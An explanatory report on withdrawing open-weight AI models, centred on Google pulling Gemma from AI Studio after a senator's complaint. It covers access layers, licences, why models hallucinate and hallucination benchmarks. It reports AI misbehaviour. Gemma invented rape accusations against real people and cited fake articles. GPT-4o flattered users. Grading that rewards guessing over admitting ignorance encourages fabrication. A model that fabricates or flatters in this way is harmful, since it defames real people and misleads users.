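# Withdrawing an Open-Weight AI Model After a Political Complaint

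## What can be withdrawn once a model's weights are public

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking its developer. Google's Gemma models, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Developers sometimes withdraw such models, or appear to. In November 2025, Google removed Gemma from one of its websites within about a day after a US senator published a letter that said the model had invented a rape allegation against her. People could still download the model elsewhere. Even if Google had taken those downloads down too, people who already had the files could still have run it. "Google withdrew the model" can therefore mean several things, and it helps to know which is meant before asking whether Google was right.

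### Weights, hosting and copies

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights. The policy report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines weights as the numbers that set how much importance a model gives to each part of its input. They thereby determine how the model behaves. The largest model in the Gemma 4 family has 31 billion weights, which take up about 62 gigabytes at two bytes each. Google says in its *Gemma 4* announcement that the file fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The two smallest models run on a phone with no internet connection.

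Many people call open-weight models open source. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term "open-weight" instead, because most developers publish the weights but not the training code or data. Meta, for example, attaches restrictive conditions to Llama and doesn't release its training code. The difference hardly matters for withdrawal, since nobody needs the training data to run a model they already have.

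The alternative to downloading is hosted access. The provider keeps the weights on its own computers, and the user sends questions and receives answers over the internet, either on a web page or through a programming interface (API) that other software can use. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are available only in hosted form, while open-weight models are often available both ways. When Google released Gemma 4, people could try it in Google AI Studio (a website for developers), businesses could run it on Google's cloud, and anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face, Kaggle or Ollama.

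Deleting an original model does not remove its derivatives, which are models made from its weights and usually stored as separate files, under new names, on other people's pages. People make some derivatives by training the published weights further on new material (fine-tuning), as the institute INSAIT did to make a Bulgarian-first model from Gemma. They make others by merging the weights of several models, or by compressing the weights, storing each number less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Copying only the design does not count, because the definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) requires a derived model to inherit another model's weights. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a substantial share of the models on public hubs (websites for storing and downloading weights) descend from a fairly small number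 of original releases. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 1.86 million models on the leading hub, Hugging Face, includes a family tree with one IBM model at the root and 146 derivatives below it.

Most weights come with a licence. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover Gemma models before Gemma 4. Anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative must also pass on Google's restrictions. Google defines derivatives more broadly than the technical meaning, including models trained to imitate Gemma. It also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that a user is breaking the terms. If Google terminates the agreement, the user must delete every copy.

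The terms for earlier Gemma models give Google only a narrow power to withdraw them. Google may terminate when a user is in breach, so a user who has kept to the terms can go on using the model even if Google regrets releasing it. Google's contractual right to restrict use remotely has no effect on a copy stored on a computer that never contacts Google. Gemma 4 has a more permissive licence, Apache 2.0, which Google advertises as giving users complete control over their models.

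### The five layers of access

People can access the same model at five layers, which this table lists from most to least under the developer's control.

| Layer | Who can switch it off | How fast | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's web page | The developer | Hours to about a day | People who use the model in a browser |
| The developer's API | The developer | Equally fast, though routine retirements come with weeks or months of notice | Applications that call the API, and their users |
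| The official download page | The developer, or the hub that stores the files | At once, for new downloads | Newcomers, and software that fetches the weights afresh |
| Copies and derivatives on hubs run by others | The uploader or the hub | No fixed time; one page after another | People looking for a copy on that hub |
| Files on private machines | Whoever holds the file | Whenever the holder likes | The holder, and anyone the holder serves |

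The best data on how long it takes to change the two hosted layers come from closed models. On a Friday in April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. By Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered users and egged them on. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company changed the model's standing instructions late that night and started to restore the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

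A provider can also shut a model off altogether within hours. Anthropic received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it had to disable both for all its customers. Those customers included US citizens, as Siddiqui (2026) pointed out in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, although the order did not target them.

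Closing the official download page stops people from downloading new copies from it but leaves existing copies running. Someone who downloaded the weights last month may not notice. Programs that fetch the weights from that page during installation will fail to install, so the closure affects new users and people who didn't keep a copy. The developer may not be the only one able to stop downloads. Google, for example, offers Gemma 4 through several hubs, and each can remove what it stores.

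At the fourth layer, the developer has to ask a hub to remove copies of the model. Anyone can report a page on Hugging Face for an ethical, legal or other reason, and under the procedure in Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide, the report opens a public discussion. The results can be inconsistent. When Transformer, for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, sent the company the addresses of models built to make sexual images of real people, it removed some and left others up. A ban on one hub also does not apply to others. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* showed that users had moved models there from Civitai, another hub, when Civitai banned them. Few people would defend these image models, and a hub has less reason to act against an ordinary language model that somebody has copied under a valid licence.

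The last layer, private machines, is the widest and includes company servers as well as laptops. A company can load the weights onto its servers and sell hosted access, which the Gemma terms expressly allow. Its customers use the model through a web page or an API, just as they would a closed model, but the original developer cannot shut down the service.

### Why a closed model can go dark and an open one cannot

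For the public, a closed model exists only in the first two layers. One company controls both, so it can end all access and later restore it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide.

Once an open-weight model is public, its developer cannot roll back all existing copies, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o with its predecessor, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

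Correcting an open-weight model is difficult for the same reason as removing it. A provider that hosts a model can correct it for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. The old version still works, as do derivatives that inherited its faults. Toh and Jain observe that once someone downloads a copy, the developer also cannot monitor or limit its use, investigate abuse, or cut off the user, as a host can.

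Supporters of open release agree with Toh and Jain, who want to keep the weights of the most capable models private, that published weights cannot be recalled. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) argues that the benefits of open release outweigh its risks, but still counts the inability to roll back a model or force an update as a net negative. The two sides disagree about how much irreversibility should weigh against research access, privacy and independence from a few large providers.

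Removing a model can still reduce harm, even though its release is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues think that deleting a model from a hub significantly hinders casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. The value of removal therefore depends on who is likely to do the harm. Closing a website may deal with much of the risk that ordinary visitors will read a false story about a real person, but it does very little to stop a small, determined group.

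A company can completely withdraw a closed model only if the weights have stayed on its own computers. If someone stole a copy, the company would be in much the same position as an open-weight developer. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, though they doubt that current security would stop the best-equipped attackers.

A developer cannot reverse the decision to publish a model's weights, so it can only revise the choices it makes beforehand. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes staged release among its recommended options. In a staged release, a developer expands access in steps and monitors how people use the model at each step. A developer that starts with hosted access can still withdraw that access before it publishes the weights.

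### Withdrawal, recall and retirement

Withdrawal means that a developer or host ends some form of access to a model it had released. A recall is an attempt to get back or disable copies that others already hold. A carmaker recalling a car usually has a register of owners and a garage that can do the repair, but the developer of an open-weight model has no list of who holds copies and no way to change those copies itself.

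The EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines a similar pair of terms in *Article 3*. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. Switching off an API that businesses already depend on looks like a recall under this wording, though most people would say the company had withdrawn the model. Both definitions depend on the aim of the measure, so a provider that asked every holder to delete an open-weight model would seem to be carrying out a recall even if nobody complied.

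Retirement is the routine form of withdrawal: a provider shuts down an old hosted model on an announced date, normally because a newer one has replaced it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models and Anthropic at least 60 days. Some applications still break despite the notice. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired model, and estimated that 82% of them came after the shutdown date, when requests to the old model were already failing. Kim's coders classed only 40% of the late changes they checked as repairs to a live application.

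Longer notice was associated with fewer late changes. For Anthropic's models, which came with two to four months' warning, 89% of changes were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI interface with a full year's warning. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of long notice, because moving off the OpenAI interface meant rewriting code, which may have pushed people to plan ahead. Still, if two months is too short for most of these programmers, they have no chance of switching in time when a model is withdrawn a day after a complaint.

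Kim also notes that users cannot keep a hosted model after it is retired, as they could a software library. They can keep open weights, so a researcher who needs the same model next year to check a result can store the file and use it regardless of what the developer does to its website. For that researcher, the main attraction of open weights is that the developer cannot recall a stored copy.

When a developer pulls an open-weight model after a complaint, the first question is which layers of access it closed and which it left open. The harder questions that follow are why it acted and under what pressure, what the closure changed for people who could still get the weights or already had them, and what rule a developer or hub should use to decide such cases.

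## The Gemma case: from a Senate hearing to removal from AI Studio

Google removed Gemma from the AI Studio website but left the API and the downloads open. It announced the change on the evening of Friday 31 October 2025, two days after Senator Marsha Blackburn told a Google executive to shut Gemma down and hours after she published a letter repeating the demand. Much of the press coverage followed in November.

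### The hearing of 29 October

The Senate Commerce Committee had called the hearing to examine jawboning, which is informal pressure by officials on private companies to restrict speech. The committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on October 29th* (2025) said the hearing would cover how the Biden administration had pressed technology companies to censor protected speech, particularly about the pandemic and recent elections. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, said in his opening remarks that the government should not be "the arbiter of truth". He also promised a bill to give Americans a right to redress when their government targets them.

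Google sent Markham Erickson, a vice president for government affairs and public policy, to the hearing. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), he told the senators that governments often ask Google to remove things, that it decides for itself, and that "sometimes that means we tell the government no". He said Biden officials had pressed Google to take down YouTube videos about Covid-19, and Google had rejected the suggestions that didn't fit its policies. He added that Google exercised the same independence over its products under the current administration.

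Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, then questioned him about Gemma. She had brought a poster of prompts and answers about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who was already suing Google over false statements by its models. Gemma had produced a story that Starbuck had been accused of child rape. Blackburn said that when "we asked" whether she had publicly defended him, the model's output said she had and cited made-up news articles. She attributed this to bias against conservatives and asked what Google was feeding the model.

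Erickson replied that Google trains its models on publicly available information and that language models hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. Blackburn told him, "Well, then you need to shut it down." Erickson said that Google worked hard to reduce these errors, that he wasn't familiar with her examples and that the company would follow up. He also said that Gemma was Google's open-source model. Neither discussed what shutting down such a model would involve.

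Blackburn made this demand at a hearing against official pressure on speech, but the two positions are not flatly inconsistent. The committee objected to officials who got companies to delete what citizens had written. No citizen had written the story about Starbuck, and few people would defend a false accusation of child rape as a contribution to debate. But Blackburn wanted the whole model switched off, which went well beyond addressing the false story.

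### The letter of 30 October

Blackburn's letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, is dated the following day. Fox News obtained it first, and Blackburn made it public on the Friday. In it, Blackburn (2025) wrote that she had since learned of another example, involving the prompt "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Gemma's answer was that during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee State Senate, a state trooper had alleged that she pressured him to get prescription drugs for her and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts.

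There was no such accusation and no such trooper, and the campaign took place in 1998. Gemma had also supplied links to news articles in support of the story. Blackburn reported that they led to error pages and to unrelated articles. She called the answer an act of defamation and part of a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures", and gave Google until 5 p.m. on 6 November to do four things:

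1. Explain how and why Gemma produced the accusation, and whether the cause lay in its training data, its fine-tuning or the way it runs.
2. Explain what Google had done to find and remove political bias in training, evaluating and reviewing Gemma.
3. Identify the tests, guardrails and filters that should have stopped libel, and describe why they failed.
4. List the measures it had taken or would take to remove the defamatory material from Gemma and prevent anything similar.

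She ended with the line from the hearing: "Shut it down until you can control it."

In her letter, Blackburn didn't mention AI Studio or say which Gemma model had produced the answer, who had typed the prompt and where, or how many attempts it took. Fox News reported that Starbuck's case had spurred Blackburn to enter the prompt herself. In *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google’s AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro (2025) reported that the smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion weights, gave the false answer, but none of the larger models or earlier generations did. Castro didn't say how many times he had put the question to each model, and a model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so his result is good but inconclusive evidence.

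AI Studio also has controls that change how a model behaves. Some settings could make falsehoods more likely, according to an Ars Technica report quoted at length in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint* (2025). An outsider can't properly repeat Blackburn's test without knowing which model and settings were used. Castro nonetheless accepted her central claim, that a Google model had invented the accusation, and in its later reply Google treated what she had seen as genuine hallucinations.

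### Google's statement

Google responded that Friday night in posts on X, which VentureBeat's *Developers beware Google’s Gemma model controversy exposes model lifecycle* quotes. Google described AI Studio as a developer tool and said users must attest that they are developers. It said it had "seen reports of non-developers" asking Gemma factual questions there, though it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool or for this sort of use. It was ending access in AI Studio "to prevent this confusion", but developers could still use Gemma through the API.

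The posts contained nothing about Blackburn's letter, Starbuck or defamation. When VentureBeat asked for more information, Google referred it back to the posts and didn't clarify whether developers' existing Gemma projects in AI Studio had been saved. Ars Technica called the company "vague about the reasoning".

Google removed the whole Gemma family from AI Studio, including the larger models that had not repeated the accusation in Castro's test. But the removal did much less than Blackburn had asked. It addressed only the last of her four demands, and only by closing one of the places where people could encounter the problem. It did not explain why the model had fabricated the accusation, and it left the model unchanged, so anyone who sent the same question through the API could presumably still get a similar answer.

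Blackburn was not satisfied, and on the Monday she said that Google still owed the American people answers and that she was waiting for its response to her letter (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *ICYMI in TechCrunch*, 2025). Her office told VentureBeat much the same and repeated the call to shut models down.

### Google's reply and Blackburn's second letter

Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president of government affairs, replied on 6 November, the day of the deadline. According to Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025), he described the fabrications as technical issues that are common to large language models and affect people across the political spectrum. He wrote that Blackburn could see this by entering a non-partisan name or one associated with different views. He blamed the fabrications on consumers' use of small open models, which Google builds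 for developers to customise and not as "factual assistants", and on users who enter "a misleading premise".

Bhatia's point about bias was well supported. When Castro asked the small model the same question about several Democratic senators, it gave nearly identical answers. Neither of Blackburn's letters included such a comparison. The remark about a misleading premise is less convincing. Asking whether anyone has accused Marsha Blackburn of rape may be leading, but it doesn't assert that anyone has, and "no" would have been a good answer.

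Blackburn told Axios that the reply was a "desperate attempt to dodge accountability". On 19 November she wrote to Pichai again, and her office published the text two days later in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). According to Blackburn (2025), Google had argued in its letter that removing Gemma from AI Studio sufficiently reduced the risk, acknowledged that developers still had full access to the model, and distinguished consumer products from developer models.

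In its posts on X, Google had presented the removal as a way to clear up confusion about who AI Studio was for. A week later, if Blackburn's paraphrase is fair, it offered her the removal as an answer to her complaint. Google may have had both reasons, but after that it's hard to keep believing that the removal had nothing to do with her.

Blackburn's main argument in the second letter was that the removal contained nothing. Developers had already exported the weights and put them to work in "hundreds of downstream applications", on platforms that Google doesn't control, and they could go on distributing variations of the model whatever Google did to its own website. She was right about this. (Her statement that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma is another matter: as Castro pointed out, the figure counts downloads of every version.)

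She also argued that Google could have prevented the harm. When she put the same question to Gemini, Google's main consumer model, it invented nothing, and she took this as proof that Gemma's fabrication resulted from Google's choices. She called the distinction between consumer products and developer models "an admission" that Google had released Gemma without safeguards it already knew how to build.

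Blackburn's closing demand doesn't fit her argument very well. In October she had wanted Google to shut "it" down, and now she wanted the company to shut its AI models down "completely" until it could control them. Complying would have shut down Gemini, which had answered her question correctly, but Google could not switch off the deployed copies of Gemma, which had answered it incorrectly. She set no new deadline and asked no new questions.

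### Who AI Studio was for

The dispute about consumer products and developer models depends on what AI Studio was for. In Google's view, developers went there to try out a model before building something with it, and they could be expected to know that a small model is unreliable on facts. On this view, somebody who asked Gemma about a senator's past was using it in a way Google had never intended. Castro defended this position, calling Gemma a "lightweight developer tool" that somebody had pushed far outside its intended use.

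Blackburn called Gemma a "publicly accessible tool" in her first letter, and her statement of 3 November referred to "unknowing users" who would take its answers as fact. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Eviscerates Meta for Lobbying Against Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) used the word "chatbot" in a heading about Gemma, although the text below it described an open-source language model. She saw little reason to care what the company had intended if a member of the public could open a web page, type a question and read a false accusation of a crime.

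AI Studio was probably designed for developers, as Google says, but Blackburn is right that other people could get in, because an attestation is only a statement by the user. VentureBeat noted that AI Studio is easier for beginners to use than Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, and that non-developers, including congressional staff, could access Gemma there. Google acknowledged in its statement that it had seen reports of non-developers doing so.

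Neither side showed that an ordinary reader had been misled. In both examples about Blackburn, the people known to have asked the questions were critics of Google testing what its models would produce. The accusation could still do harm, because anyone else who asked could have received the same answer. But the confusion Google said it was preventing and the harm to unknowing users that concerned Blackburn were both mostly hypothetical, whereas developers who used Gemma in AI Studio as Google had intended did lose access to it there on 31 October.

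### Gemma 4 arrives, and Gemma 3 disappears

Five months later, Gemma returned to AI Studio in a new generation. Google's API release notes for 2 April 2026 announce that two Gemma 4 models, with 26 and 31 billion weights, are available in AI Studio and through the API. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) reports that Google offered the two smallest models through a separate app, AI Edge Gallery. So the Gemma 4 models in AI Studio were much larger than the model Castro blamed for the accusation.

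This might have been a precaution, or it might equally have been a matter of convenience, since Google designed the small models to run on phones and had little need to host them. Google gave no reason in the release notes, and The Next Web's report of the launch doesn't mention the earlier removal. Google's stated reason for that removal, in October, was that non-developers had been asking factual questions in AI Studio, and nothing about a new generation of Gemma would obviously stop them. Google hasn't said whether it thought Gemma 4 would handle such questions better, had changed who could use AI Studio, or had become less concerned about the problem.

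Gemma 3 seems never to have returned to AI Studio, where Google had launched it in March 2025. The release notes have no entry for its return, but they also have none for its removal on 31 October. Stronger evidence is that Google soon retired Gemma 3 from the API as well. In the forum thread *Gemma 3 discontinued*, a developer complained about an email sent less than a month after Gemma 4 launched, which announced that five Gemma 3 options would be removed and only two Gemma models would remain. The developer had been using the older models for quick tasks because Gemma 4 was slower.

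By early May 2026, users in another thread, *Gemma 3 API not working*, were reporting that requests to Gemma 3 failed with an error that the model could not be found. One of them posted the list of models the API then offered, which included two versions of Gemma 4 and none of Gemma 3. This looks like an ordinary retirement after a replacement arrived. It disrupted anyone who had built on hosted Gemma 3 much more than the October removal had, but hardly anybody outside the forum noticed.

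### Did one complaint force Google to withdraw its model?

People who cite the Gemma case as a warning tend to summarize it in a way that needs some adjustment on nearly every point. They say that a single complaint from a politician forced Google to withdraw an open model.

Google heard from two people, in three ways, that Gemma was inventing sexual crimes. Starbuck had sued before the hearing, and TechCrunch reported, in an article that Blackburn's office republished, that his claims covered Gemma as well as other Google models. Blackburn then raised Gemma in front of a Google vice president on the Wednesday, and her letter followed. The complaints were closely connected, since Blackburn took up Starbuck's case and then asked Gemma about herself, but together they gave Google more evidence than one senator's bad experience with a chatbot.

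"Forced" is the hardest word to judge. The case for it rests mainly on timing. Google left Gemma in AI Studio after Starbuck sued, then removed it within hours of the publication of a senator's letter. Ars Technica wrote only that the change "appears to be tied" to the letter, and timing alone can't support a much stronger claim. Google's wording adds a little support, since its description of a non-developer asking Gemma a factual question fits what Blackburn had done. Her account of the November reply is stronger evidence.

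The removal may have had other causes. Erickson had promised on the Wednesday to follow up, and two days is a plausible time for a large company to review the examples and decide what to do, so the hearing may have mattered more than the letter. Google's lawyers, already facing Starbuck's suit, may also have wanted fewer people generating false stories on a Google page. The letter contained questions and a deadline, but no order that Google had to obey. Google's conduct also suggests it had a choice, since it left the API running and the weights online, and later rejected the senator's account of bias.

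Blackburn's intervention, at the hearing and in the letter, most likely prompted Google to remove Gemma from AI Studio when it did, since the timing would otherwise be a strange coincidence. It is much harder to tell from outside whether Google gave in to pressure or fixed a problem that a senator had happened to point out, and Google's brief explanation doesn't settle it. Erickson had assured the committee two days before the removal that Google makes such decisions independently, and a short account of how it made this one would have helped to show that.

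Google withdrew access to Gemma through a web page. *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (Nusca, 2025) accurately reported that the model was no longer available to developers in AI Studio. Gemma itself was not gone, as the table shows, although readers could have taken the headlines to mean that it was.

| Form of access | Before 31 October 2025 | After 31 October 2025 | By early May 2026 |
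|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 in AI Studio | Open | Closed | No sign of a return |
| Gemma 3 through Google's API | Open | Open | Closed, after Gemma 4 replaced it |
| Gemma 3 weights | Open to download | Open to download | Still usable by anyone with a copy |
| Gemma 4 in AI Studio | Not yet released | Not yet released | Two larger models, from 2 April |

When Gemma was removed from AI Studio, people with no programming skills lost the easiest way to use it on a Google site, while developers with an API key lost only a convenient place to test prompts.

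## Why the model invented an accusation, and what could fix it

Researchers understand fairly well why models like Gemma invent stories like the one about Blackburn, but nobody outside Google can trace this answer to its source.

### How a false answer gets written

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and the text so far, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The model doesn't look anything up unless someone has connected it to a search engine.

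Blackburn's prompt asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. Articles about rape accusations against politicians are presumably mostly about politicians who have faced one, and very few articles report that a senator hasn't. An answer describing an accusation is therefore fairly likely text, whatever the facts. Once the first few words have set the story in an election campaign, the model continues with details typical of such stories, including an accuser, an account of what happened and some press coverage. Web addresses are also text, so a model can produce one that looks right but leads nowhere. This explanation is an inference from how such models work in general. It fits the answer Blackburn quoted, which had the right state and office but was eleven years off on the date of the campaign.

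Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why training leaves models prone to this. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the statistics of a huge body of text. Some of what it has to learn follows a pattern, as spelling does. Birthdays follow none, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing true statements is at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones. Leaving out some correction terms that are usually small, the relation is:

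error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting true from false

If a model can't tell somebody's real birthday from the 364 wrong dates, it can't reliably write the real one either. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document it learned from was accurate. Even DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion weights, gave three different wrong dates when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for Kalai's birthday, although they had told it to answer only if it knew.

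A model could still say "I don't know", and the second stage of training, which turns a text imitator into an assistant, ought to encourage that. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who tune for high scores end up with models that guess.

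Human feedback encourages the same behavior. Annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that they prefer answers that agree with them. Training on this preference for agreement rewards a model for going along with whatever a leading question seems to assume.

Gemma was not the first model to invent an accusation against a real person. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) records that ChatGPT accused a professor of sexual misconduct, citing an article that didn't exist, and accused a mayor of bribery when he had been the whistleblower. The mayor's name probably appeared near the word "bribery" in accurate reports, and the model got his role wrong.

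### How often models fabricate

No published test appears to have measured how often Gemma 3 invents accusations about real people. The closest figures come from tests that ask other kinds of questions, and Gemma does poorly on most of them.

Small models answer factual questions less accurately than large ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model with one billion weights answered 2.2% correctly, and the scores rose with size to 4.0%, 6.3% and, for the 27-billion model, 10.0%. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 44.3%. The smallest Gemma model was also trained on only two trillion tokens of text, compared with fourteen trillion for the largest.

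A low score doesn't show how often a model fabricates, since it might decline to answer the questions it can't get right. Jung and Gonen (2026) measured fabrication directly in *PhantomBench*. They recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, discarded any that turned up in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and asked models about the rest. Since these things don't exist, any information a model gives about them is fabricated. Asked for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and supplied a second name for the disaster. The test includes no people, but Blackburn complained of much the same behaviour.

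Two other benchmarks use real subjects. *KGHaluBench* (2026) sorts answers into those that match the subject's description, those that don't, and abstentions. *MUCH* (2025) counts false claims in answers in several languages.

| Test and measure | Gemma | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *PhantomBench*: fabricated answers, all invented names | Gemma 3 12B: 73.3% | Llama 3.1 8B: 7.3% |
| *PhantomBench*: fabricated answers, invented medical terms | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
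| *KGHaluBench*: answers that don't match the entity | Gemma 2 9B: 58.7% | Llama 3.1 8B: 30.0% |
| *MUCH*: share of claims that are false, in answers with at least one false claim | Gemma 3 4B: 68.0% | Llama 3.1: 42.4% |

The *KGHaluBench* row is the most informative, because the two models in it matched the entity's description equally often, 38.8% of the time. Llama fabricated about half as much because it abstained more. Small size explains why a model doesn't know something, but it doesn't oblige the model to answer anyway. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions, the lowest hallucination rate of all, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a model about the size of the one that Castro blamed for the accusation. (The rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. A model that declined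 everything would score a perfect zero, so the figure says nothing about whether MiniCPM5-1B is useful.)

Larger models don't always fabricate less. When Jung and Gonen asked Qwen 3 models questions about place, such as where an invented event happened, the 14-billion-parameter version fabricated answers 16% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter version did so 43% of the time.

The study also varied how much the question took for granted, which bears on Bhatia's complaint about misleading premises. On average, six models fabricated answers 16.2% of the time when asked whether an invented thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, so premises do matter. But Blackburn's prompt was closer to the first kind of question, and even on that kind, Gemma 3 12B fabricated answers for 33% of invented terms and 48% of invented events, works and places.

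*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the closest thing to a test for false accusations, though it comes from another developer. Before releasing its open-weight models, the Swiss team tried to get them to confirm lawsuits that had never happened and to produce false biographies of private people. The models rejected the invented lawsuits almost every time, except in Serbian, which the team had included as a language with little training text. The report gives no rates, so it can't serve as a benchmark for Gemma, but it shows that a developer can check for this kind of harm before release.

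### What one bad answer proves

A single false accusation shows that the model's error rate on that question is above zero, but gives little indication of how high it is. If somebody asked once and got one false answer, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. If they asked a hundred times and got one, it runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Without the number of attempts, a reader of Blackburn's letter can't tell which case applies.

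A small number of clean answers is equally weak evidence. If a model gives a false answer with probability p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%. After one clean answer, this limit is 95%. After 300, it is almost exactly 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would answer 300 questions without a false answer about 4.9% of the time.

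The 300 answers have to be independent. With the randomness switched off, a model will normally give the same answer 300 times, which counts as only one observation. The bound also applies only to the wording, name and settings tested. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because a website that received ten thousand such questions would still publish about a hundred false accusations.

If Castro asked each of the larger Gemma models only once, they could have given clean answers at almost any error rate below 100%. The same goes for Blackburn's test of Gemini.

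### The claim of political bias

Blackburn cited false stories about conservatives as evidence of bias, but conservatives were the people she and Starbuck had asked about. Examples collected this way would look the same whether or not the model treated Democrats any better.

A proper test would ask the model the same question about many politicians from each party, excluding anyone who has actually faced such an accusation and matching the rest by sex and by how much has been written about them. It would collect many answers about each politician and compare how often the model invented an accusation for each party. Distinguishing a 20% rate from a 30% rate with reasonable reliability takes about 290 independent answers per party. Answers about the same senator tend to be similar, so ten answers about each of thirty senators would provide better evidence than three hundred about one.

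Nobody seems to have published such a test for Gemma. Castro's comparison with Democratic senators is a rough version without counts. It makes a large partisan difference unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

There is better evidence that fabrications can lean politically in other ways. *Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 21,727 American news articles and a question about each, then picked out the sentences in the answers that the article didn't support. A classifier labelled 67.5% of these sentences as left-leaning, and 63.2% for articles from right-leaning outlets. Blackburn could reasonably cite this, but Gemma wasn't among the models tested. The classifier was also only moderately accurate (an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect), and it would produce the same pattern if it tended to label bland sentences as left-leaning. The study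 measured slant in the wording of answers about news, not a tendency to accuse Republicans of crimes.

Party labels can also affect a model's judgement. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) had Llama 2 judge whether politicians' statements were true. Adding the speaker's party raised its accuracy on Democrats' statements from 48% to 74% and lowered it on Republicans' from 60% to 57%. Llama 2 is an old model and the task was again different, but the result is a good reason to run the matched test on Gemma.

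A later complaint about Gemini is less informative. *Google Gemini declares only GOP senators violate hate speech policy* (Murray, 2026) reported that the author Wynton Hall had asked Gemini which senators had made statements that broke its hate speech rules, and that it named several Republicans and no Democrats. Blackburn was one of them, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Accused of Political Bias in Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). One prompt can't show how stable the list is. The list is also a judgement about real statements, so deciding whether it was unfair would require separately checking what senators of each party had said.

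On present evidence, the accusation against Blackburn looks like ordinary fabrication about a person the model had little information about. The bias claim is unproven, but Google could test it in an afternoon.

### Does Gemini's better answer prove the harm was avoidable?

Gemini's clean answer partly reflects its greater knowledge, though Blackburn took it as proof that the harm came from Google's choices. Gemini is a far larger model that holds more knowledge than could fit in a two-gigabyte file, and Google also connects the consumer version to web search. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a variant of the earlier test, and that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% correctly.

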